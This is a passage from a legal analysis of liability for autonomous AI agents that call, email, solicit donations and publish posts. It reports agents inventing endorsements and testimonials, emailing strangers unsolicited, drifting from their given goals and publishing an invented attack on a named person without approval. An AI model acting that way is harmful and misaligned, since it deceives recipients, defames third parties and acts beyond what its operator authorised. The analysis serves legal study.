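The basic $500 doesn't depend on carelessness or knowledge, so it wouldn't help Mara that the agent chose the numbers while she slept. Her knowledge matters only for the increase. TCPAWorld's *RINGING UP TROUBLE* (2026) describes a case in which a Michigan federal judge let a claim over a lender's prerecorded voicemails proceed but dismissed the allegation that the lender had acted wilfully or knowingly. Mara could likewise argue that she didn't act wilfully or knowingly in the first night's calls. That argument would be much weaker if she ignored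 complaints the next morning and left the phone line connected.

Precautions are a defence to only some claims. A person who receives more than one call in a year in violation of the Do Not Call rules can seek up to another $500 per call, but the caller has a defence if it carefully set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. The statute contains no equivalent defence for the artificial-voice ban, so an operator who tested her agent for a week could still owe $500 for every artificial-voice call it made without consent.

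Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $500, so large totals depend on class actions, in which one recipient sues on behalf of all recipients. Defendants often oppose these suits by arguing that consent has to be examined person by person. The Constitution may also limit the total. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit told a trial court to reconsider whether a $925 million award against ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, was too severe.

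### When a seller is liable for its vendors' calls

Lamb v. Mortgage One Funding, filed in federal court in Michigan on 24 February 2026, concerns AI calls that an outside firm may have made. According to MPA's *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender*, a Pennsylvania resident on the Do Not Call Registry received a call in January. A voice with awkward pauses and odd inflection said it was part of "the Mortgage One Funding rate team" and offered to lower his monthly payment. It suggested it was returning his call, though he denies ever contacting the company. It then transferred him to a man who said he was with Mortgage One and continued the pitch.

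The suit seeks damages, alleged to total more than $5 million, for everyone who received similar calls over four years. According to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026), the complaint alleges that either the lender or telemarketers acting for it were responsible. No ruling appears to have followed.

If Mortgage One ran the AI agent, then Mortgage One placed the calls. If a vendor ran it, the plaintiff has to show that the vendor was Mortgage One's legal agent, and recent rulings differ on how much detail a plaintiff must give about that relationship in the complaint.

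In August 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed Cosenza v. Nice North America. David Cosenza had heard an artificial-sounding pitch for home security, asked for a representative, and received the address of the company's website. TCPAWorld's *"DEFENDANT AND/OR ITS AGENTS" IS NOT ENOUGH* explains that the court saw no evidence of apparent authority in the call, because a caller can't create authority by naming a seller. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the seller had allegedly approved the scripts, let the callers use its name and given them access to its systems.

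A Texas court dismissed a similar suit against Powur, a solar company, in March 2026. Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) reports that a man claiming to be from Powur had even told the plaintiff that the earlier calls came from its "marketing team". The ruling weakens the case of the plaintiff in Lamb if he can rely only on what the callers told him. His case would be stronger if he could prove that the man who took over the call worked for Mortgage One, because the lender would then have been accepting the vendor's leads.

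In a March 2025 ruling, by contrast, a Florida federal judge kept Urban Solar in a case even though there were two other firms between it and the person called. Urban Solar had allegedly hired one firm to find customers within set parameters, and that firm had hired another to make the calls. The judge held that the exact relationship between the companies had to be decided on evidence, according to National Law Review's *FLORIDA IS CALLING* (2026).

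AI agents could make this kind of control easier to prove. A seller that configures a vendor's agent usually writes its instructions, lets it use the seller's name and connects it to a system for quoting prices. The vendor's logs may record these facts, which are much the same ones the Illinois court found missing in Cosenza. The early dismissals matter because a plaintiff whose case ends before discovery can't demand those logs.

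Suppliers of calling technology can face claims too. In 2024, voters in New Hampshire received AI-generated calls imitating President Biden. Two companies sued over the calls argued that they hadn't "initiated" them, but National Law Review reports that in March 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the claims against them. A phone company that only carries a call faces less legal risk than one that helps plan and place it.

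### Commercial email

Mara's agent can email strangers without their consent. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires a commercial email to have accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address, a notice that it is an advertisement and a working way to opt out. The sender must honor an opt-out within ten business days.

These duties fall on whoever "initiates" an email, which the Act defines as sending it or procuring it. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing another person to send an email on one's behalf. If Mara hired a marketing firm, both she and the firm could be initiators. When she runs an agent herself, no other person is involved, so the better reading is that she sent the emails. She then couldn't defend herself by saying she hadn't intended to procure a particular message.

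Email providers aren't initiators if they only perform "routine conveyance", which means automatically handling a message for which another person chose the recipients. A company that hosts agents for its customers may not qualify for this exception, because if a customer types "find me buyers" and the company's software finds the addresses, it is hard to say that another person chose the recipients. No court appears to have decided this question.

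The FTC can seek up to $53,088, a limit it set in January 2025, for each unlawful email if the defendant knew or should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. For 10,000 emails, the maximum is about $531 million. Actual penalties are far lower. Verkada, a security camera maker, agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million over allegations that it sent marketing emails without a way to opt out or kept emailing people who had opted out.

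State attorneys general and internet access providers harmed by spam can sue under CAN-SPAM, but recipients can't. The Act overrides most state laws on commercial email but allows those against deception. California, for example, lets recipients claim $1,000 for a commercial email with forged sender information or a misleading subject line. CAN-SPAM doesn't require prior consent, but the laws of many other countries generally do. In the EU and the UK, for example, a business generally needs consent before it sends marketing emails to individuals who aren't already customers.

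### The emails from AI Village

AI Village, an experiment run by the US nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. The project's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

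Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had built a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and the charity Heifer International had declined to use it. The agents nevertheless told other charities by email that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. When promoting a puzzle game, they invented testimonials from teachers.

CAN-SPAM probably didn't cover these emails, because it applies only when an email's main purpose is to promote a commercial product or service, and the tool and the game were free projects of a nonprofit. A company that sent the same emails to sell software would have needed to include an opt-out and a postal address. Even then, CAN-SPAM mostly regulates sender information and subject lines, so an invented endorsement in the body of an email would be a problem under other laws.

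On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. One of them found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change and sent him a thank-you note, which made him furious. CAN-SPAM didn't apply because the email wasn't commercial. The email included a notice that he was interacting with an AI system.

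Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, objected less to the agents' mistakes than to Sage letting them email strangers without human review. US email law doesn't require that review. Sage responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails. That instruction would matter in a later dispute because it shows Sage knew what the agents might do.

An agent that emailed the security technologist Bruce Schneier in 2026 was trying to earn money, which makes CAN-SPAM more likely to apply. The Act has no minimum number of recipients, so it covers even a single email offering to do paid work or sell a product, and the agent's operator would have to include the required information. A plain request for money would probably fall outside the Act because it advertises nothing. Charity law wouldn't apply either unless the agent claimed a charitable purpose.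 The operator could still be liable for fraud if they knew the agent was lying to get the money.

### Asking for donations

About 40 US states require charities to register before asking residents for money. Most also regulate paid fundraisers, who may have to register, post a bond and file their contracts. Definitions of a paid fundraiser vary, but they generally cover a person or company that is paid to solicit for a charity. Software is not a person and is not paid, so any duty to register falls on the charity or the company that runs the agent.

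AI Village's agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium in 2025, and $510 for Doctors Without Borders in 2026. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to less public interest. Nothing suggests that the charities paid Sage, so it probably wasn't a paid fundraiser in either year. States also tend to worry more about people who handle donations than about people who share a link. In 2026 the agents sent donors to Every.org, a donation platform. California has regulated such platforms since 2023, so much of the compliance work there falls on Every.org.

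The 2026 appeal was also fairly open about its source. In a forum post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents, named the charity and linked to the donation page. But the agents still made mistakes. *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, a post by gemini-3-1-pro, corrects earlier versions that had mistaken one agent's $232 for the previous year's total. That error probably mattered little to donors, since their money was going to the same charity. A false claim about how the charity spends donations would be much more serious.

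States can punish misleading appeals for donations, but fraud is harder to prove when an unattended agent makes the appeal. In Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates (2003), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied about how much of each donation reached a veterans' charity. The Court stressed that the state had to prove the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. An operator who hasn't read an agent's appeal can argue that they didn't know it was false. The Court left it less clear whether a state can penalise careless falsehoods.

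It is less clear whether companies that sell AI fundraisers must register. Givzey offers universities and other institutions an AI avatar that sends donors personal videos by text and email. The company says it raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A charity that buys ordinary mailing software is plainly doing its own soliciting. But when the product chooses what to tell each donor and keeps up the conversation, a regulator could reasonably argue that the vendor is soliciting for pay. The vendor's best answer would be that the institution sets the instructions, approves the messages and receives the money directly.

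Asking by phone would be riskier than asking by email. The Do Not Call rules don't cover tax-exempt nonprofits, and FCC rules let them make up to three artificial-voice calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. But a charity needs consent, written or oral, before making an artificial-voice call to a mobile phone. If AI Village's agents had called a few dozen strangers on their mobile phones instead of emailing them, Sage could have owed each person $500.

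### Must an agent disclose that it is an AI?

No general US law requires an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI. California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

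The law would rarely apply to Mara. She would have to intend the deception, and her agent's failure to mention that it is an AI isn't enough. Requests for donations aren't sales. The law's definition of "online" refers to public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover private emails or phone calls.

Maine bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly tells them otherwise. The consumer's likely impression matters more than the operator's intent. Utah generally requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI only when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some high-risk services. Utah also bars companies from defending against consumer-protection claims by arguing that generative AI made the statement. California has a similar ban on blaming an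 autonomous AI, but Utah's law expressly covers what the AI said.

In September 2024, the FCC proposed requiring phone callers to disclose the use of AI when they ask for consent and when the call begins. It doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. Under its existing rules, a caller using an artificial voice must identify the business behind the call but doesn't have to disclose that the voice is artificial.

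The EU goes further under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

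The duty to tell people about the AI therefore falls on the provider, which is roughly the developer. But someone who builds an agent from another company's model and puts it into service under her own name can also be a provider, so Mara might be one. Operators have a separate duty to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Text that an agent publishes without human review wouldn't be exempt.

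AI Village's disclosures would probably satisfy both California and the EU. Pike was annoyed even though he knew an AI had written to him. Willison noticed that signing the emails with a model's name led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in sending them. A disclosure that names the operator is more useful to someone who wants to complain, and US rules on calls and commercial email come closer to requiring one than the bot laws do.

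### The FTC's power over deceptive selling

The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices, which requires no proof of intent, also applies to a business that uses an agent to sell. If Mara's agent tells customers that teachers recommend her app, and no teacher does, the FTC could order her to stop. To obtain civil penalties, it usually needs to show that she broke a more specific rule and knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful.

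The FTC's 2024 impersonation rule fits the Heifer emails well. It bans falsely claiming a business's endorsement in commerce, and it counts nonprofits as businesses. The FTC generally has no authority over genuine charities, so it probably could not have enforced the rule against Sage. That limit would not protect a software company whose agent invented the same endorsement.

The FTC also enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which restricts prerecorded sales calls and covers companies paid to raise money by phone for charities. In a comment on the FCC's inquiry into AI calls, the FTC described using all its existing tools against harms from AI.

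So far the FTC's cases have mostly concerned what people claim about AI products. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents that could supposedly replace human sales staff. The FTC accused the company of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds, with some losing as much as $250,000. The alleged deception was in Air AI's own marketing, so the case didn't depend on anything its agents told customers over the phone.

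The FTC's case against Rytr dealt more directly with a developer's responsibility for generated text. Rytr's writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that it gave users the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the settlement order, concluding that the original complaint hadn't shown a violation. Critics had argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the FTC hadn't identified any false review that Rytr's customers had published.

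That objection is weaker when the developer's software sends the message itself. When an agent invents a testimonial and emails it to customers, the software carries out the deception as well as making it possible. But the FTC would still have to decide whether to pursue the developer or the business that deployed the agent, and it does not appear to have brought a case over an autonomous agent's own sales pitch yet.

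## How should responsibility be divided among operator, developer and platform?

Others besides the FTC have to choose between the business that deployed an agent and the company that built it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who pays for damage an agent does, or how careful developers have to be. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't divide liability among them. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to divide it, with quite different results for Mara.

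### Reasonable care instead of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape laws that depend on intent by using software that has none. They want courts to apply an objective standard, which compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a law requires intent, courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts. Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies contains a similar presumption.

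The actual malice rule exists because people who fear lawsuits keep quiet, and the public then loses true statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for a subjective standard doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. Designers would have to take reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output, testing the model and updating it. A warning to users wouldn't excuse careless design. People who publish a model's output would have to take reasonable steps to check it, and Mara took none. Ayres and Balkin would also hold people liable for negligently using a program that nobody has properly trained and regulated.

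One objection to Ayres and Balkin's proposal is that Mara and the developer can still fear lawsuits, even if the software can't. A developer facing negligence claims from every politician might train its model to avoid discussing politicians, and readers would lose accurate criticism too. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' rights generally give speech the same First Amendment protection as speakers' rights do. That answer seems to work against them, because the same protection would include the actual malice rule. Their proposal is much safer when private figures sue, since US law already lets private figures win by proving negligence.

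*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disputes the starting point. It argues for inferring a program's intent from its conduct, and supports this with experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. If the reviewer were a public figure, she could try to use this theory to attribute the agent's disregard for the truth to Mara.

### Is a false sentence a defective product?

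Product liability places responsibility on the developer, because only the developer controls the model's training. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would classify frontier models (the most capable AI models) as products. The bill would treat their developers as the manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The AI LEAD Act, as congress.wiki reproduces it, would generally require a person alleging a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks.

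Mara's agent combines two products, a model that made up the accusation and a framework that published it without human approval. The reviewer could propose a model that doesn't generate accusations against named people without a source, or a framework that requires approval by default. Each maker would presumably argue that the safeguard fit better in the other's product.

It's also uncertain whether words can be a defective product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook to pick mushrooms and eating them. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use like an instrument, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might resemble the charts. An agent is more like an instrument than a book is, because it acts. The reviewer would still have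 a stronger complaint about the missing approval step than about the sentence.

The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle. US product liability generally covers physical injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. Reputational loss falls under defamation law, which has its own limits. The EU's new product liability directive has much the same gap. A legislature could extend product liability to these losses, but for now it suits someone physically injured by an agent's bad advice far better than it suits the reviewer.

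*Agents of Chaos* mentions another route, unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. The developer might have made only a few dollars from Mara's nine days as a customer, so this remedy would be better at punishing a large pattern of conduct than at compensating one victim.

### Making whoever benefits pay

Under strict liability, the reviewer would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Supporters argue that whoever gains from an activity should also bear its losses, and that an outsider shouldn't have to reconstruct what the software did. Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argued that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable rule.

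A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, even if the victim can't prove negligence or a defect. These harms presumably don't include one person's ruined reputation.

A broader rule, covering anyone who benefits from a deployment, makes it hard to identify a defendant. Mara gets publicity for her app, the developer gets a subscription fee, and the network sells advertising beside the post. Mara may have gained the least, since her app is free. Supporters could make the rule clearer by limiting it to whoever set the agent running for their own purposes. It would then be close to an employer's vicarious liability, except that nobody would need to show an employee had committed a tort.

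The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to strict liability. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers who defame private people. A later decision left some doubt about whether this rule covers statements on purely private matters. Strict liability for defamatory posts is therefore mostly unavailable unless US courts decide that AI output isn't speech. It works for artificial-voice calls because the law on those calls doesn't depend on what the caller says.

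### Yao's three kinds of interaction

According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law about AI currently depends on how much the user controls the output and how much the developer can foresee uses and harms. Mara exercised little control and her developer could foresee little about her app, so each can argue that the other is to blame. Yao tries to resolve this by looking at how the person and the AI divided the planning.

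When a person uses AI purely as a tool, they control each step. Mara might write the accusation herself, ask a chatbot to make it snappier, read the result and post it. She would be liable as if she had used a word processor. The developer would face only the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings.

In collaborative planning, the person may set a goal and leave the steps to the AI. Suppose Mara tells the agent to answer bad reviews, and it invents the secret payments to answer one. Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor. A client who chooses the result but not the method generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, so liability would shift towards the developer or deployer that let the agent publish unchecked. Collaboration can also mean that the AI recommends a post and Mara publishes it. She would then have a duty to question the recommendation, and the developer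 could be at fault if its product hid how uncertain the claim was.

In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with one nobody gave it. An agent asked to promote a budgeting app might start accusing a local judge of taking bribes, with nothing in its records connecting the judge to the app. Yao treats this as a frolic, which ends the operator's vicarious liability. The developer would be strictly liable for a design that let the agent drift without checking back with the person, although Gertz would be an obstacle if the claim were for defamation.

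Courts would use the agent's log to classify the harmful step, not the whole incident. They would check whether a person set an overall goal, whether the recorded subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary, such as affecting a third party, without confirmation. A missing confirmation breaches a duty to ask, but doesn't by itself make the step count as drift.

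Yao applies this to the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. The operator's decision to delegate coding and blogging was collaborative planning. The agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and publishing it without confirmation raised a question about design. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

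The contractor comparison seems too generous to operators. It implies that Mara becomes less responsible as her instructions get vaguer, but responsibility under US agency law depends on the right to control, which she had. Yao partly answers this objection by treating users as at fault when they knowingly give an agent broad autonomy. Knowingly choosing an autonomous mode could increase the user's share of responsibility, but it wouldn't excuse a design that lets an agent publish invented accusations about strangers. With Yao's correction, Mara's liability depends mainly on whether she was careless, and the contractor comparison adds little.

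Yao's approach also fits a packaged product better than a home-made agent. Because Mara assembled her own agent and left it unchecked, much of Yao's reasoning about developers applies to her.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes and that people may get into the habit of clicking through confirmations without reading them.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

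Economists of law often favour holding liable whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked whether some AI companies should bear a larger share of liability because they are better able to identify and reduce risks. For an agent's post, the party best able to prevent harm changes from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who can act | A cheap precaution | Evidence they are likely to hold |
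|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Train the model to require a source before accusing a named person | Test results, earlier complaints, records of requests to the model |
| Instructions | Operator and framework author | Require approval for posts about named people | Instruction files, default settings, permissions |
| Posting | Operator | Read the draft | Log of prompts, tool calls and approvals |
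| After a complaint | Operator, then platform | Stop the agent and take down the post | Complaint emails, account details, posting times |

Mara could have read the post in under a minute. No developer can check the facts behind every sentence its models write, so the operator can usually stop a particular false statement with the least effort. But a developer that reduces invented accusations protects people from every operator who uses its model, including those who don't care whether its output is true.

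*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the laws that bind humans. Compliance is easier with a rule such as "don't call without consent" than with defamation law, where the agent has to determine whether an accusation is true. A developer can still train a model to detect when it has no source for an accusation.

Judging the truth of millions of posts in advance would take the network a lot of work. Taking a post down after a complaint with good evidence takes little effort, but Section 230 removes most of the network's legal reason to do so. *Operational Agency* argues that the case for protecting platforms in order to protect speech is considerably weaker when the speakers are autonomous agents. The argument is persuasive for a network that admits only agents. But on an ordinary network, people also use agents to publish things they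 want to say, and a host that fears liability may delete those posts whenever someone complains.

These costs are a reason to make operators liable when they fail to review posts about named people, and developers liable for faults that reasonable testing or earlier complaints would have revealed. Platforms should have a duty only after they receive a well-supported complaint. In the United States, Congress would have to amend Section 230 to create that duty.

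Any such division depends on evidence, and the parties who hold it have reasons not to preserve it. Yao would count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. In Mara's case that is probably Mara, because her framework keeps its records on her computer. An operator of a packaged agent may have only the history that the developer chooses to display. Even in a complete log, a model's written explanation of a step may not reflect what actually produced that step.

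### Dividing a $1,000,000 loss

Suppose the accusation costs the reviewer $1,000,000 in lost contracts. A court finds Mara 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the network 10%. Mara is insolvent, and Section 230 protects the network.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The reviewer collects $300,000 from the developer but can't collect Mara's $600,000 or the network's $100,000, so she bears $700,000 of a loss that was not her fault. Some courts don't assign fault to an immune party such as the network. In those courts, Mara and the developer would divide the whole loss 60 to 30, and the developer would owe about $333,000.

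Under joint and several liability, the reviewer can collect the full $1,000,000 from any liable defendant, so the developer pays all of it. The developer may then seek repayment of the others' shares, called contribution. Its claim against Mara is worthless, and it probably has none against the network, because contribution normally requires that the other party was liable to the victim. The developer therefore pays $700,000 more than its share.

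Many states use a compromise. In Texas, a defendant generally becomes jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. Mara would be jointly liable for the full amount but unable to pay it, and the developer would owe only its own share of $300,000. Other states spread an insolvent defendant's share among the rest. If the network counted in that calculation, the developer would take on three quarters of Mara's $600,000 share and owe $750,000 in total.

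The case for joint liability is that a careless company should bear the cost of Mara's insolvency before an innocent reviewer does. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would authorise joint liability across the companies involved in a frontier model. Developers can object that a 5% share of the fault could then cost them as much as a 95% share. They might respond by refusing customers who couldn't repay them, which would exclude many hobbyists. A threshold well below Texas's, perhaps 25%, would meet part of the developers' objection and still protect the reviewer here.

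Under either rule, the reviewer still recovers nothing from the developer if she can't prove it was at fault, as Mark Walters couldn't against OpenAI.

An operator nobody can find has the same effect as an insolvent one. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that making agents legal persons wouldn't solve this problem. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can be located and questioned, but an agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position.

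### What contracts can and can't change

The developer's terms of service may include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the developer's losses from claims about how the customer used the model. Such a promise would be worth nothing from Mara, who is insolvent. If the operator were instead a solvent company that had made this promise, under several liability it would pay the reviewer $600,000 and reimburse the developer for the $300,000 the developer paid. The operator would therefore bear the full $900,000 the reviewer collected, and the developer would bear none of it despite being 30% at fault.

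Terms can also cap what the developer owes its customer, often at roughly what the customer has paid. If Mara compensated the reviewer and then asked the developer to contribute, that cap might limit how much she could recover.

These clauses can shift losses between the contracting parties, but they don't bind the reviewer or waive her claim, because she never agreed to them. A disclaimer can still weaken her case if readers see it, as the warnings to Riehl weakened Walters's suit.

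Even so, indemnities can weaken the incentives that liability is meant to create. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers routinely pass liability to deployers who have little ability to test or secure the models. According to the institute, its strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations". But a complete ban on indemnities would go too far if it covered an operator who ignored clear instructions and used an agent to smear someone, because the developer would have a fair claim to be repaid.

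### Insurance

Insurance can pay damages that an insolvent operator cannot. If Mara had a $500,000 policy that covered the claim, the reviewer could recover $800,000 under several liability instead of $300,000.

The operator probably doesn't have insurance that covers what her agent posts. Homeowners' policies often leave out defamation unless the customer buys extra cover. Standard business policies usually cover it, but insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them applies to the part of a business policy that covers libel, so an operator who is insured against defamation may still not be covered for the agent's posts.

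Other insurers see a market in AI liability. Yao notes that HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced such cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also suggests that insurers could charge less for agents with approval steps and good logs. That would give operators a reason to install safeguards before anyone sued them, provided insurers checked that the safeguards were in use. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, but this would be hard to enforce against an anonymous operator running free software at home.

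### The SAFE AI Act draft and the case against wider liability

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in the US House that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Two Democrats and one Republican are behind the draft, called the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. One sponsor calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

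The reviewer is a third party, and neither Mara nor the developer intended the accusation. But publishing a sentence about someone is less obviously an action "against" them than breaking into their computer is. A rule limited to unintended actions would also give developers a reason to argue that the operator wanted the attack. That would be hard to disprove if the operator was anonymous and had switched between models, as in Shambaugh's case. If the rule required no fault, a developer sued for defamation would rely on Gertz.

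Other proposals differ on who should be liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable, but only for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would protect developers that publicly explain how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would remain liable for errors, The Independent reports.

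The Lummis bill reflects the industry's best argument: a general-purpose developer can't supervise every use, while a professional user knows the subject and can check the output. This argument is reasonable for a lawyer who reads a draft before filing it, but much weaker for an agent like Mara's, whose operator has no special knowledge and reads nothing. Applying it there would leave the reviewer with only an insolvent defendant.

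Developers also argue that they can't foresee the particular harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injury, replies that accepting this argument misallocates responsibility when only the way the harm came about was new or obscure. The concern that unpredictable liability would discourage useful products is stronger, because a developer could avoid most defamation claims by stopping its model from criticising anyone.

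The industry and its political allies accept some liability. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks support making developers financially responsible, though they prefer existing liability law to new rules. OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation includes liability for severe harms and gives developers no blanket protection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that this is stated as a single principle, which others would have to turn into a workable standard. A standard written for severe harms might not cover a case like the reviewer's, and under existing law she would still have to prove what a careful developer would have done differently.
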